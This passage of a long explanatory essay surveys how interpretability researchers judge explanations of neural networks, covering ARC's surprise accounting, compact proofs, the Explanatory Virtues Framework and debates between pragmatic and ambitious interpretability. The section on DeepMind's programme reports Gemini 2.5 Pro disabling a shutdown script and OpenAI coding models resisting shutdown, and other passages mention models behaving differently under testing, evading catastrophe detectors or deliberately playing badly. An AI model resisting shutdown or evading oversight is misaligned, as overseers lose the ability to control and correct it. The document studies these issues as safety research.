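E and Var are the average and variance over the variable in the subscript. The left side is G's squared error in a typical context, and the right side is the error of N random runs. G may use only about as much computation as those runs, and π may be only about as long as θ. The same G has to work for every network with the same architecture, but each network gets its own π.

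If the context is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, so an explanation of the permitted length cannot list an answer for each. It has to describe something about the network from which the answers follow.

ARC believes this because a surprising average must have some source. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a rough analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Different parts of the circuit may use the same inputs and so tend to agree, in which case π can record this. Or it may be that only ten of the bits matter, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. Then there is nothing more to explain, but π can list the bits that matter, and G can check every combination. If G had time to check only 512 of them, it would do little better than sampling, which is why the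 principle claims only that G can match sampling.

The principle concerns whether a good explanation exists, not how to find it. ARC hopes to use a second algorithm that follows the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, taking about as long as the training itself. Starting after training may not work, because most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and an attacker could do the same to a network.

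### Counting the surprises

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, is stricter. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left over, given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of calling a coin toss correctly. An explanation becomes more surprising each time something in it happens to be true for no apparent reason.

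ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible input combinations, and without any explanation each could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Suppose we notice that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. Adding the 1 bit for the explanation gives a total of about 107 bits.

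The bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so the last gate computes "A or not A", which is always true. Checking this takes 23 bits, one for each gate or pair of positions that had to match, and leaves no surprise. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating it, so there is probably no better explanation.

ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of optimisation that selected the network, with both measured in bits. If training had to find one setting in a thousand, for example, it applied about 10 bits of optimisation. By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorised its answers, as long as no explanation has less total surprise.

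### A network with ten parameters

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network it analyses takes a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

This network has two hidden units. It updates them after reading x₀ and again after reading x₁, each time replacing any negative result with zero. It then scores each position and chooses the one with the higher score. Δ is the score for x₁ minus the score for x₀. The network is right if Δ is negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger.

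ARC built a perfect version by hand. After the first step, its two units hold x₀ and −x₀, and after the second they hold x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, with any negative value replaced by zero. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the units hold (3, 0) and then (2, 0). The network scores the first position 2 and the second −2, so it correctly chooses the 3.

The trained network follows the same plan with less tidy weights. If we draw every pair (x₀, x₁) as a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, depending on which units are above zero at each step. Within each wedge, Δ is linear:

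Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive but differ from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges, Δ has the right sign even if the coefficients are unequal. For example, in the wedge where x₀ is positive and x₁ is well above it, a₁ is larger than a₀, so a₁x₁ must exceed a₀x₀ and Δ has the right sign.

The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the coefficients need to be almost equal. They agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048), but the small difference still causes mistakes when the two numbers are very close. For example, if a₀ were 1.0005 and a₁ were 1, the pair (1, 1.0003) would give a Δ of 0.0002, and the network would wrongly choose 1.0003 as the smaller number.

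All the mistakes therefore lie in two thin slivers between the line x₀ = x₁ and the line where Δ is zero. Together the slivers cover an angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians in the full circle. The test inputs come from a normal distribution and are equally likely to fall in any direction, so the error rate should be about

1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. ARC got it from a few calculations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to produce an equally precise estimate.

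The surprise comes from the checks that ARC had to make along the way:

| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four harmless wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two wedges | about 22 |

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that selected the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it separately, so the claim of full understanding is a little less certain than the arithmetic suggests.

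### Where the method stops working

Checking every wedge works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The next network ARC describes has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region, and its estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network but is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

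The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden units and is 95.3% accurate on lists of ten numbers. ARC worked out what some of the units do. One approximately stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one, or zero if they are all negative. Others track the largest number when one recent number is left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy.

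ARC calls its explanation incomplete, though many interpretability papers would end here and present it as a success. ARC has used the sparse connections of only five units, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. It hasn't matched most of the trained network's units to units in the handmade one. Its descriptions are approximations whose errors grow as the units become more complex, and it hasn't accounted for those errors. Most importantly, ARC can't use what it knows to estimate the 95.3% well.

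Sampling is hard to beat here. Ten thousand random runs would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. They would take roughly 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. ARC has challenged other researchers to match this from the weights. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests testing each method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

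### Progress since January 2026

ARC's biggest advance since then concerns untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied ordinary layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate the means of the activations in each layer, how much they vary, and how they vary together. More precise versions also track relationships among three or four activations at a time.

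For networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that, for any fixed depth and a sufficiently demanding accuracy target, sampling needs more computation than their method, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width.

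The results for rare events are the most relevant to ARC's purpose. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error below 30%. At such low probabilities, the event would usually not occur in that many runs, and guessing zero would be more accurate than sampling.

However, a random network has no learned structure to explain, so π can be empty. Wu and colleagues say that trained networks remain a key challenge and will probably require access to the training process. They admit that the conjecture behind their work is bold. It would imply that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and strategies, without having them play.

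In June 2026 ARC opened a contest to improve on these methods. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks in the main round have 32 layers and the prizes total more than $150,000. Contestants may use sampling. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), the contestant skye_nygaard reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling baseline. The entry ran every network on the same set of carefully spaced inputs and used a faster way to multiply matrices.

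This is a clever way to estimate an average, but it requires no understanding of any particular network. So beating sampling isn't enough to show that somebody has an explanation. The estimate also has to be mechanistic, and ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC admits in the same overview that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case in which someone points out structure to an estimator.

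The AlgZoo challenge also seems to be open. In August, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, called matching sampling on these networks "surprisingly difficult" in the abstract for a talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026). Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, wrote under his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us".

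A reader replied that they had already calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, using a tool they had kept private. Their figure agreed to six decimal places with the accuracy measured on a random sample. An independent calculation would probably agree that closely only if the sample contained many billions of inputs, so the reader's calculation may have used the same inputs as the sample.

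### Proofs of performance

A mechanistic estimate can be wrong, so some researchers instead use what they know about a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

Anyone can prove the exact accuracy of such a network by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. To find shorter proofs, the researchers studied how it works. It has one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. With these facts, a proof can cover all the inputs while checking far fewer cases:

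| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the parts of the network separately and check simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation and check still fewer cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last proof is only 16 times shorter than the middle one and loses another 25 points.

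The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces each unexplained activation with whatever would do the most damage. Unless the proof rules it out, it has to allow for small errors in different parts of the network all pushing in the same harmful direction. These worst cases build up quickly as the number of parts grows.

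ARC supported this work but considers proofs unworkable for large networks for this reason. When ARC analyzed the same kind of network, it followed the middle proof but estimated the unexplained errors instead of assuming the worst about them. The results were much closer to the true accuracy but came without a guarantee.

Later results fit ARC's pessimism about large networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to turn a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once, into a proof, so that no person has to write one for each task. The method gave informative bounds for single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but for the whole model the errors were too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

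### Verification without understanding

A critic could accept all of this and still object that it has little to do with explanation, because knowing that a network is 95% accurate is different from knowing how it gets the answers right. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy exactly but teaches us nothing about attention. The same worry applies to guarantees about circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a way to certify that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous range of inputs, but two different circuits could both be certified this way.

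Gross and colleagues measured how much of the network each proof treated as a black box, and found that shorter proofs generally left less unexplained. Proofs based on a more faithful account of the network also tended to give better guarantees for their length. This is why *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations that researchers found by other means. A proof may be unreadable, but in these cases people used their understanding of the network to write it.

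ARC wants to automate the search for explanations, so it can't give that answer. A reader of Christiano's announcement asked whether anyone could find the rules of chess in ARC's explanation of a chess program. Christiano replied that the explanation would definitely not teach a person the rules. The explanation would let us calculate how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program sometimes played badly on purpose, the explanation would not contain the statement "the model is not trying", but the program's estimated chance of winning would fall in those games.

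ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but more or less concedes that it may not be "interpretability". If nobody reads the explanation, people lose the chance to notice something they weren't looking for. An engineer could use a mechanistic explanation of the pneumonia classifier to find out how the scores would change if every film lacked the metal token, and the answer would expose the shortcut, but the engineer would have to think of the token first.

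### Whether average performance is the right target

A network's average performance can also hide what people most need to know. A perfect explanation of why the pneumonia classifier did well on films from its own two hospitals wouldn't by itself show that it would do worse in Indiana. A model that behaved well only during testing would have an excellent average test score.

ARC replies that we can average anything we can compute, including the verdict of a catastrophe detector. If a model would do something terrible on one input in a billion, its average loss on ordinary tasks would barely change, but the average of the detector's verdicts would be the rate of catastrophe, which is the number we want. ARC's methods have their biggest advantage over sampling when that rate is tiny. Christiano also expects that knowing why a model does well on its training data would let us predict when it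 will stop doing well.

This is a reasonable defence of averages, but it depends on things nobody has yet built. The detector would have to be reliable even on a model that has learned to evade it. The estimator also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Researchers can specify one for random numbers, but nobody has a formula for chest X-rays or for what people type into a chatbot. ARC proposes to learn this description from samples, though it has spent very little time on the details. Its reasoning is that the inputs, unlike the model, have not been through training that could make them deceptive.

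ARC also hopes to recognise when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, as the classifier does when it relies on the token. The overview reports that nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation in ARC's sense, but he puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

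## Simplicity, unification and other marks of a good explanation

In 2023 and 2024, two research teams explained how a small network learns group operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling the same cards. Both explanations looked valid, but they attributed incompatible mechanisms to the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin *Evaluating Explanations* with this case. They write that without agreed criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences.

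When two explanations fit all the evidence so far, another experiment can sometimes decide between them. But researchers can't run every experiment, and in the meantime they have to choose which explanation to believe, or at least which to test next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose comparing the qualities of the explanations themselves. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework lists "virtues", which make an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. They distinguish these from "values", the qualities that researchers reward in practice.

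### Four accounts of a good explanation

The framework combines four accounts from the philosophy of science. In the Bayesian account, the confidence an explanation deserves depends on the evidence and on what people knew before. The historian Thomas Kuhn listed five grounds for choosing a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The physicist David Deutsch wants explanations to be hard to vary as well as testable. In Hempel's nomological account, good explanations appeal to general laws.

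The examples in this table concern the explanation that the pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital's metal token.

| Account | Virtue | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian and Kuhnian | Accuracy | It makes the results already in hand probable | It leads us to expect worse performance in Indiana |
| Bayesian | Precision | It allows only a narrow range of results | "Covering the token lowers the score by 0.2 to 0.3" is more precise than "covering the token changes the score" |
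| Bayesian | Prior probability | It was plausible before the results came in | Other networks have learned shortcuts |
| Bayesian | Descriptiveness | It fits each result taken alone | It fits the score of each film |
| Bayesian | Co-explanation | It accounts for results together, beyond fitting each one | One shortcut accounts for the token's effect and the drop in Indiana |
| Bayesian | Power | It is precise about single results | It gives a narrow range for one film's score |
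| Bayesian and Kuhnian | Unification, or scope | It is precise about how results go together | If covering the token lowers one film's score, adding it should raise another's |
| Kuhnian | Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself | It doesn't also state that the network ignores the corners |
| Kuhnian | Simplicity | It has few parts or a short description | One head detects the token, not forty |
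| Kuhnian | Fruitfulness | It correctly predicts things nobody had yet observed | Balancing the training data will weaken the shortcut |
| Deutschian | Falsifiability | Some possible result would count against it | The score might stay the same without the token |
| Deutschian | Being hard to vary | Changing its details spoils its predictions | Replacing "token" with "heart" gives the wrong predictions |
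| Nomological | Lawfulness | It draws on general laws | It cites a law about how networks learn from unbalanced data, if there is one |

Co-explanation is easier to grasp with numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, for an explanation E, as

log [P(all the results | E) / (P(result 1 | E) × P(result 2 | E) × …)]

Suppose the two results are that covering the token lowers the scores and that the classifier does worse in Indiana. One explanation is that the classifier uses the hospital either heavily or not at all, with equal probability, and that heavy use produces both results. Each result then has a probability of 1/2, and so does the pair. A rival explanation has a separate reason for each result, also with a probability of 1/2, so the pair has a probability of 1/4. Both explanations give each result the same probability, but the first makes the pair twice as probable. Using base-2 logarithms,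 the first explanation's co-explanation is 1 bit and the rival's is 0.

Simplicity is harder to define, because the framework includes three measures of it. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is the number of bits needed to write it down, and complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with a single feature from a set of a million, while another uses two features from a set of 64. The first description is more parsimonious because it uses fewer features, but the second is more concise because it takes only 12 bits to pick out two features from 64, compared with about 20 to pick out one from a million. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and others trained autoencoders to minimise the number of bits instead of the number of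 active features. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, this change prevents features from splitting into needlessly narrow ones and provides a principled way to choose the size of the set.

### How existing methods rate

The complete record of a network's calculations on one input is accurate, precise, consistent and causal. But it is enormously long, it yields no new predictions, and a separate record is needed for each input. It also isn't hard to vary, because a small change to one weight usually makes no difference to performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important explanatory virtues, and the record lacks all three.

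They also rate four methods that researchers use, according to how well each method takes the virtues into account:

- Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and assumes that the network treats every member like a typical one. This is testable, and as simple as the researcher wants, but it doesn't identify causes.
- Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and simplicity. They also get some credit for co-explanation, because the same features have to describe every activation in a layer. But researchers can add more features without giving a reason, and some features hardly affect the output, so the explanations may be easy to vary.
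- Circuit analysis is causal and testable. It does poorly on unification and lawfulness because researchers usually study one circuit at a time, and few general principles predict which circuits a network will contain.
- Compact proofs come out best. An inaccurate or vague explanation gives a weak guarantee of the network's performance, and a complicated one gives a slow proof, so researchers can measure accuracy and simplicity together.

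This comparison is a little unfair to the first three methods, because they produce explanations, while a compact proof evaluates an explanation that somebody has already found. The ratings are also the pair's own judgements, and Jaburi has helped to develop compact proofs. Still, they have a good reason to favour the proofs. An unnecessary detail makes a proof longer, but a researcher may face no penalty for adding the same detail to a circuit diagram.

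### Why a zip file doesn't explain anything

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think of explanation as compression. A good explanation uses the regularities in many observations to describe them briefly. For example, the sentence "The classifier gives higher scores to films from Mount Sinai" replaces thousands of separate scores, though it loses some detail.

Zipping the classifier's parameters also compresses them, and it preserves every number exactly, which no explanation in English would do. But the zip program uses patterns in the stored data, such as repeated sequences, and these needn't have anything to do with hospitals or lungs. To answer a question about the classifier, an engineer would have to unzip the file and work from the original seven million numbers.

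The zip file lacks what the framework's appendix calls local decodability, meaning that people can use one part of an explanation without going through all of it. An engineer who wants to know about the token can look up the statement about the token. The parts also have to be relevant to the engineer's question. A compressed file with an index would let the engineer retrieve any single weight, but it would explain no more than the file without one.

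Some networks have an even shorter description. The training code for modular addition can generate all the sums the network trains on, so a page or two of code and the random starting values would be enough to reproduce every weight. But as with the short programs that Lillicrap and Kording describe, someone could read every line without learning how the trained network works or that it uses waves to add.

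### How much precision to ask for

A longer explanation can be worth having if it covers more cases. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 films as "pneumonia" or "clear", and two rules predict its labels. The short rule uses only the token, takes 20 bits to write down, and predicts 900 labels correctly. The long rule also uses cloudy lungs and the type of scanner, takes 60 bits, and predicts 990 correctly. Listing the exceptions to either rule takes about 10 bits per film, which brings the total to about 1,020 bits for the short rule and 160 for the long one.

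| Labels we want to get right | Short rule with exceptions | Long rule with exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 20 bits | 60 bits |
| 990 | 920 bits | 60 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,020 bits | 160 bits |

The two rules tie at 904 films, with the short rule giving better compression below that number and the long rule above it. Someone who wants a rough idea of the classifier should choose the short rule, while someone who has to predict nearly every label should choose the long one. The last row is little use to anyone, because a list of ten odd films doesn't help predict the next film's label.

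*Dmitry's Koan*, a 2025 blog post by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, addresses this kind of choice. It argues that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision."

Vaintrob describes two silly extremes in explaining a language model. One is to count which words tend to follow the previous two or three. These counts account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained model and Llama, Meta's large language model. But a program that used only the counts would write worse than a very small language model, because small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in quality. The other extreme is to demand an explanation of every bit of noise the network picked up in training.

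Vaintrob thinks an explanation can leave out even some of what helps the model with new text. For example, fans may have copied a line from an obscure story onto a few dozen websites, so that it appears in both the training data and the test data. A circuit that memorises the line improves the test score, but it matters much less than one that represents Paris.

Vaintrob proposes comparing explanations at the same level of loss. Researchers would make slightly worse versions of a network by choosing random weights close to the original ones, and check whether a finding still holds in them. Vaintrob hopes that memorised lines will disappear before general abilities do, but admits that loss may not be the best measure of precision.

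### Explanations that can fit any result

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a comparison of explanations of the seasons from Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is unfalsifiable, since a year without seasons wouldn't count against it. The myth of Demeter is better because it can be tested. Demeter makes the world cold once a year, when her daughter visits Hades, so winter should come everywhere at the same time, but Australia has winter during the northern summer. The myth could also be told with other gods and make the same predictions. The real explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, can't be varied this way, because without the tilt nothing would make the seasons differ between the hemispheres.

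The framework turns this idea into a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

The formula penalises the Demeter myth because we can delete the gods, keep "it gets cold once a year", and lose no accuracy. It doesn't penalise swapping Demeter for another goddess, because the swap changes neither term.

Researchers can make the same kind of repair to a claim about a network. If switching off the head that supposedly detects the token doesn't change the pneumonia score, they can reply that another head took over. Networks do compensate in this way, but the same reply could defend a claim about any head, so it makes the original claim much harder to falsify.

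*Evaluating Explanations* includes the philosopher Samuel Schindler's test for such repairs. An added hypothesis is ad hoc if it explains the awkward result but neither the original explanation nor background knowledge supports it. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, researchers saw the backup heads start copying names, which supported the hypothesis. For the X-ray model, someone would have to identify the backup head and predict that switching off both heads lowers the score. That prediction could turn out to be false, and it probably would be if either head were replaced with a different one.

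### Level, time and scope

Two explanations may also differ because they answer different questions. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, time span and how far they generalise. It uses this classification to map research on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from its prompt without a change to its weights, and on grokking.

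Grokking is a delayed leap in performance. A network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly starts getting the new ones right. Here is how three explanations connected with it might fit on the four axes:

| Explanation | Level | Mode of analysis | Time span | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network adds by using a Fourier transform | Groups of units | Tracing a mechanism | After training | Some networks that do modular addition |
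| Training goes through memorisation, formation of a circuit, and cleanup | The whole network | Tracking a mechanism as it develops | The whole of training | Networks that grok similar tasks |
| Grokking happens only once the weights reach a region where small changes hardly affect the loss | All the weights together | Mathematical theory | The period before the leap | Possibly any network |

All three accounts could be true at once, because the first describes how the finished network adds, while the other two concern why it learned to do so late. But *ExPLAIND* (2025) offers a rival to the second. It replaces that account's last two stages with the formation of a "representation pipeline" and the alignment of the parts that encode the inputs with the parts that read out the answer. Both accounts cover the same period at about the same level, so researchers can compare how well they describe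 a given training run.

Some people see more competition between levels of explanation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that grokking may be a regularity or even a law if it develops similarly across domains, and calls a mechanistic explanation "not a satisfactory goal". But people who want to know why a metal rod gets longer in a fire can use both a law and a mechanism. The law that metals expand when heated lets them predict that other rods will lengthen too, and the faster vibration of the atoms explains how it happens. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) expects similar cooperation in the study of networks, with mechanistic research discovering phenomena that theorists then try to derive from first principles.

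*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) takes three levels of explanation that cognitive scientists have long used and applies them to language models: the function that shapes a system, the solution it finds, and the way weights and units carry out that solution. An explanation at one level limits the possible explanations at the others but doesn't replace them. Knowing that a network does modular addition rules out most algorithms, but not the clock method or the pizza method. If a proposed algorithm can't produce the network's answers, it conflicts with the explanation of what the network computes, and at least one of the two is wrong.

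### Whether the virtues point towards truth

The framework depends on the virtues being signs of truth and not just conveniences for researchers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely assume this. They say they hope readers will agree, and refer them to Schindler for the argument.

The case is strongest for fruitfulness. Einstein's theory predicted how far the sun would bend starlight before Arthur Eddington measured it in 1919, and a false theory would have been very unlikely to give the right figure. The explanation of the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model has similar support because it predicted mistakes that nobody had yet seen.

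Counting also provides a decent argument for simplicity. Suppose an experiment has 20 yes-or-no results, and a false explanation gets each one right half the time. Any particular false explanation has about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting them all. Only about a thousand explanations are 10 bits long, so we shouldn't expect any false ones among them to fit by luck. But about a trillion are 40 bits long, and about a million of those would fit. A long explanation that someone found by searching therefore deserves more suspicion than a short one that fits equally well.

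But this argument is about lucky guesses. It doesn't show that networks are simple, and some clearly aren't. In the network that copies its input to two components, A and B, the circuit with only A is simpler than one with both, but switching off A shows that the simpler circuit leaves out half of what the network does.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models are like this throughout. They describe many mechanisms of uneven quality that work in parallel and may support, duplicate or drown out one another, and they say that several combinations of these mechanisms may be enough for the same task. If they are right, a researcher who prefers a single neat mechanism will often choose a false explanation, or at best a badly incomplete one. Simplicity could still help researchers choose among explanations that pass tests like switching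 off A, but it is a poor reason to skip those tests.

Grokking suggests that the link between simplicity and truth can change during training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note that the network's internal representations become simpler when its performance leaps. Before the leap, saying that the network has memorised the answers is closer to the truth than attributing an elegant algorithm to it, even though a full list of the answers would be much longer than the algorithm. A researcher who always chose the shorter explanation would therefore be right about the network only after the leap.

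Unification is an uncertain guide too. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) points out that many phenomena can result from the same underlying mechanism, and in such cases a unifying explanation is also the true one. Induction heads may be an example, since models seem to reuse them for many tasks. But GPT-2 and Pythia choose between "Mary" and "John" with different circuits, so a single explanation for both models would be tidier but wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that conspiracy theories are unusually good at connecting separate facts. They reply that such theories lack simplicity, so simplicity has to correct for unification, and the framework has no formula for weighing the two.

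Researchers could also give up the claim to truth. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) combines explanations from many models in an attempt to recover patterns that help people make decisions, without claiming that any explanation gives the true causal mechanism. This position is consistent, but it would not help anyone decide which of the two accounts of group operations was right.

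A more direct test would be to build networks from known programs, as Sun and Toneva did, collect pairs of explanations that fit a network equally well, and count how often the simpler or more unified one is correct. *Evaluating Explanations* cites collections of networks suitable for this test but doesn't run it. Even if the simpler or more unified explanations were usually correct, the result might not hold for trained networks, because programs that people write are probably tidier than what training produces.

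## Usefulness as the test of understanding

Researchers can also judge an explanation by what it allows people to do, but they disagree about how much to rely on this test. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would measure its progress on practical tasks. A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking only for himself, defended the goal of understanding networks fully.

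### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* starts from the goal of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well, where AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team can't experiment on future systems, so it chooses an intermediate goal, called a "North Star", and a proxy task on which researchers can measure progress using today's models. If the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

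The team also recommends starting with the simplest method and trying complicated ones only when it fails. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown did, the model always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the extra line, so confusion may not explain every case.

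The team has three main reasons for this programme. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and cares most about the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. It believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers go faster when they can check each one. It also thinks partial understanding is often enough. In its view, networks have some understandable structure that produces the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and the field's successes have come from the understandable part.

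One reader objected that nobody could have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before Newton and Darwin developed their theories. Asking researchers to justify their work by its expected impact might therefore discourage them from pursuing the most important discoveries. Another reader replied that nearly all progress comes from more modest steps. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to do it, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it.

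*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues for undirected research with a story about Venetian glass. Around 1600, Venetian craftsmen were grinding lenses for spectacles. Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope, impressed the Senate by spotting distant ships, and then pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to. After a reader pointed out that Galileo had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time, Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story fits Google DeepMind's advice fairly well, because Galileo started with a tool that worked and made observations that bore on a real dispute. But a strict demand for practical results would have limited the telescope to uses like spotting ships.

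### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives two main reasons for pursuing a fuller understanding of models. One is that understanding can separate hypotheses that behaviour can't. A model that behaves well in every test may be trustworthy, or it may be hiding other aims, as in deceptive alignment. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout reveals little, and together they can mislead. Understanding a model's internals is more like using a debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect it, and can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

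The other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing which changes would break it than someone who got it working by trial and error. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

The second reason is harder to assess, because the best examples of full understanding come from tiny models, including the sparse ones that Gao's team built to be readable. Gao hopes researchers would learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Google DeepMind answers that much of what the field learns doesn't transfer well, and open-ended study of tiny models can easily turn up quirks that larger ones don't share. But a trick that works on this year's model may also fail on later ones, and its users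 may have less warning that it will.

Gao and Google DeepMind both want regular feedback, but they disagree about which measurements to trust. Gao favours causal scrubbing and the test that puts predicted activations back into the model. Google DeepMind doesn't know what to conclude from an error that shrinks but doesn't reach zero. It would judge full reverse-engineering by results on tasks, as it judges everything else.

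### Whether anyone could hold all the detail

A reader of Gao's post asked what "full understanding" would mean. The reader thought it was unattainable if it meant that some person could answer any question about a large model, because reality is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no human can hold it all in mind.

Gao's side could make the weaker claim that a person could answer any particular question given enough time to look up the relevant parts. The reader replied that this person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which would mean dealing with all the detail again. Gao's side could then claim only that its answers are more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, but the reader saw little reason to call that ambitious.

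The second step is the strongest part of the objection, but it doesn't quite show that a person must hold everything in mind. A computer could check that the unexamined parts don't matter, as it does in a compact proof. Nobody can yet do this for a large model. The reader still wanted people to work on ambitious interpretability, partly because its results seemed more likely to apply to very different systems.

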